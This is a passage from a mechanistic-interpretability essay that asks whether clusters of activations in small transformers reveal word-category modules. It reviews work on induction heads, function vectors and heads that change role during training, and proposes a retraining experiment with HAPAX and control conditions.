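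The activation clusters mostly followed word type, with separate clusters for punctuation, verbs and function words, whereas the feature clusters mixed these types. Both clusterings can be clear and still disagree. Suppose a model settles its prediction in the first layer for half of all numerals and half of all names, and in the last layer for the rest. The activation vectors could form two perfect clusters, numerals and names, while the features form two perfect clusters of early and late predictions. In a large sample, the index would be about 0. Someone who took the activation clusters for modules would expect a division between numerals and names and miss the one between early and late predictions.

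The low index is therefore a good reason not to infer modules directly from activation clusters. It doesn't rule out modules for categories, because Kerce designed the features to ignore which token was involved. If numerals had their own heads, the features that record each head's attention should partly reveal this, but differences in the depth at which predictions settle could hide it. A related analysis with more detailed features found clusters organised mainly by this depth.

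The architecture may also have lowered the agreement. Each token's embedding passes unchanged to the last layer, which makes the activation vectors there likely to cluster by word type. An ordinary transformer can overwrite the embedding as it adds context, so its index might be higher.

Separating parts of a network can also make it a worse language model. Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, tested a related design with 29 million parameters. Keeping the heads fully independent raised the loss on new text by 8%, while a milder restriction raised it by 2.5%. If a category module appeared in such a network, the restriction might have caused it, and an ordinary network might not have one.

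### Heads that appear together or change roles

Changing the training text can affect several mechanisms at once. In *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) trained models with 17 million parameters on two artificial languages. In one, each token depended only on the few tokens before it. The other had a grammar that divided documents into sections, paragraphs and sentences, with separate sets of words for subjects, verbs and objects.

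In the model trained on the grammar, induction heads appeared at about step 6,000, and function vectors became much stronger at about the same time. A function vector summarises a task from examples and helps the model perform it when a researcher inserts the vector into a prompt without examples. Neither mechanism appeared in the model trained on the simpler language. If the two depend on each other, a change that prevents induction could also prevent function vectors. HAPAX suggests that they can develop separately, because heads that carry function vectors still formed and mattered for its tasks.

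The order of learning is more relevant to categories. By about step 4,000, before induction heads appeared, the grammar model had learned to give most of its probability to tokens that the grammar allowed. It therefore didn't need induction heads to learn much about which kinds of word could come next. In the Pythia models, groups of class means also appear before induction heads.

Rohweder and colleagues attribute the appearance of induction heads and function vectors to the grammar's hierarchy, which they call sufficient but not necessary. Their comparison doesn't isolate hierarchy, because some of the grammar's rules also vary between parts of a document, so earlier text helps to predict later text. The simpler language follows the same rules everywhere, so text before the last few tokens doesn't help prediction and an induction head would be useless. Training a model on a language without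 hierarchy whose rules changed between documents would separate the effect of hierarchy from that of varying rules.

They also report that the grammar model shows a Hydra effect, in which later layers compensate for the loss of an earlier one. But they measure how far the correct token's score falls at one layer when they remove the layer before it. A fall shows that the later layer depended on the earlier one, not that it compensated for the loss.

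A head's role can also change during training. In *What a Small Autoregressive Transformer Briefly Learns and Then Forgets*, Li and Sreedhar trained a model with 11.5 million parameters on simple stories and gave it eight tests of sentence structure. On three tests, performance peaked between steps 180 and 2,130 and then fell in all five seeds. Scores dropped from 74% to 24% for recognising the end of a sentence and from 89% to 64% for adjective order.

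In two further seeds, Li and Sreedhar traced the end-of-sentence collapse to the first three layers and found one critical head per seed, though not the same head in both. At the end of training, some heads helped on one test and hurt on another. This suggests their function had changed, since a head that had only deteriorated should not have opposite effects. Li and Sreedhar present the result as a hypothesis for further testing, and the evidence for the layers was weaker in one seed (z = 1.83) than in the other (z = 2.85).

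*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes a similar change in a public model with 160 million parameters, where a set of copying heads made predictions worse early in training and later improved them. An ordinary model and a retrained one could therefore differ because one has reached a later stage of this change. They could also differ because of the random seed. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) warns against treating a circuit as established until it has appeared from several random starting points.

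### A retraining test for category clusters

The missing experiment would combine HAPAX with the cluster maps. The 3-million-parameter model and Pythia-14M are suitable because researchers have already mapped their clusters and both are small enough to retrain many times. Each condition would need several seeds.

| Training condition | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | How much clusters vary between seeds |
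| HAPAX | Whether clusters form with little reward for copying |
| As many tokens omitted from each category as under HAPAX, but at random | Whether clusters weaken because the model receives less training on a category |
| Ordinary loss on text with varied cues | Whether clusters depend on a rule tied to one symbol |

The third condition is necessary because repetition is unlikely to be spread evenly across categories. Suppose HAPAX omits 60% of numerals, because many occur in repetitive tables, but only 20% of names. Numerals might then cluster less well simply because the model learned from fewer of them. Şahin and colleagues' random control matched the total number of omitted tokens in each context but not the number in each category.

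Another version of HAPAX could avoid rewarding the model for suppressing repeats. It would omit only some repeated pairs, keeping just enough that an earlier "cat sat" made "sat" neither more nor less likely after the next "cat". Neither copying nor suppressing repeats would then improve the model's predictions.

All the models would read the same new text, and the experimenter would record activation vectors and susceptibility vectors separately. A simple measure of clustering is the share of a numeral's nearest neighbours that are different numerals, leaving out copies of the same numeral so that repeated tokens don't count as a category. The experimenter would also separate numerals that complete a repeated pair from those that don't, and compare models with the same loss on unrepeated tokens instead of the same number of training steps. Overall loss would be a poor basis for comparison,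 because failure to predict repeated text could account for much of the gap between HAPAX and the ordinary model, whose losses at step 5,000 were 3.76 and 2.67.

If numerals clustered as well under HAPAX as in the category-matched control, strong induction would not be necessary for the cluster. If only the repeated numerals clustered less well, copying would probably explain part of the cluster. If all numerals clustered less well, it could mean that induction helped the model learn the category, or that HAPAX harmed learning more generally. In the second case, categories that rarely involve repetition should also cluster less well.

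The condition with varied cues is meant to weaken explanations based on skip-trigrams or on rules that use only the preceding token. For example, the training text could write each power with "\*\*", a caret or words, chosen at random. If exponents formed a separate cluster for each notation, the clusters would probably depend on the symbols. If they formed a single cluster, a rule for one symbol would not explain it. But the varied text might have taught the model a broader category that it would not have learned from ordinary text.

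Wang and Murfet show that a small change in the training data can alter what a model learns. They trained transformers to judge strings of brackets, using examples that fitted two rules equally well. The nesting rule requires brackets to be correctly nested, while the counting rule requires only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. On new strings that distinguish the rules, the models gave the nesting answer 31% of the time on average. After they added almost correctly nested strings to the training data, the average fell to 0.4%, and all 100 retrained models had learned the counting rule.

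For this reason, the experimenter should also run ablations in the retrained models. If a numeral cluster survived without induction heads, the experimenter would then find the components that matter most for predicting numerals, switch them off, and measure the loss on numerals, names and punctuation. A numeral module should pass the tests of separability and generality in models trained from different seeds, even if it consists of different heads in each model.
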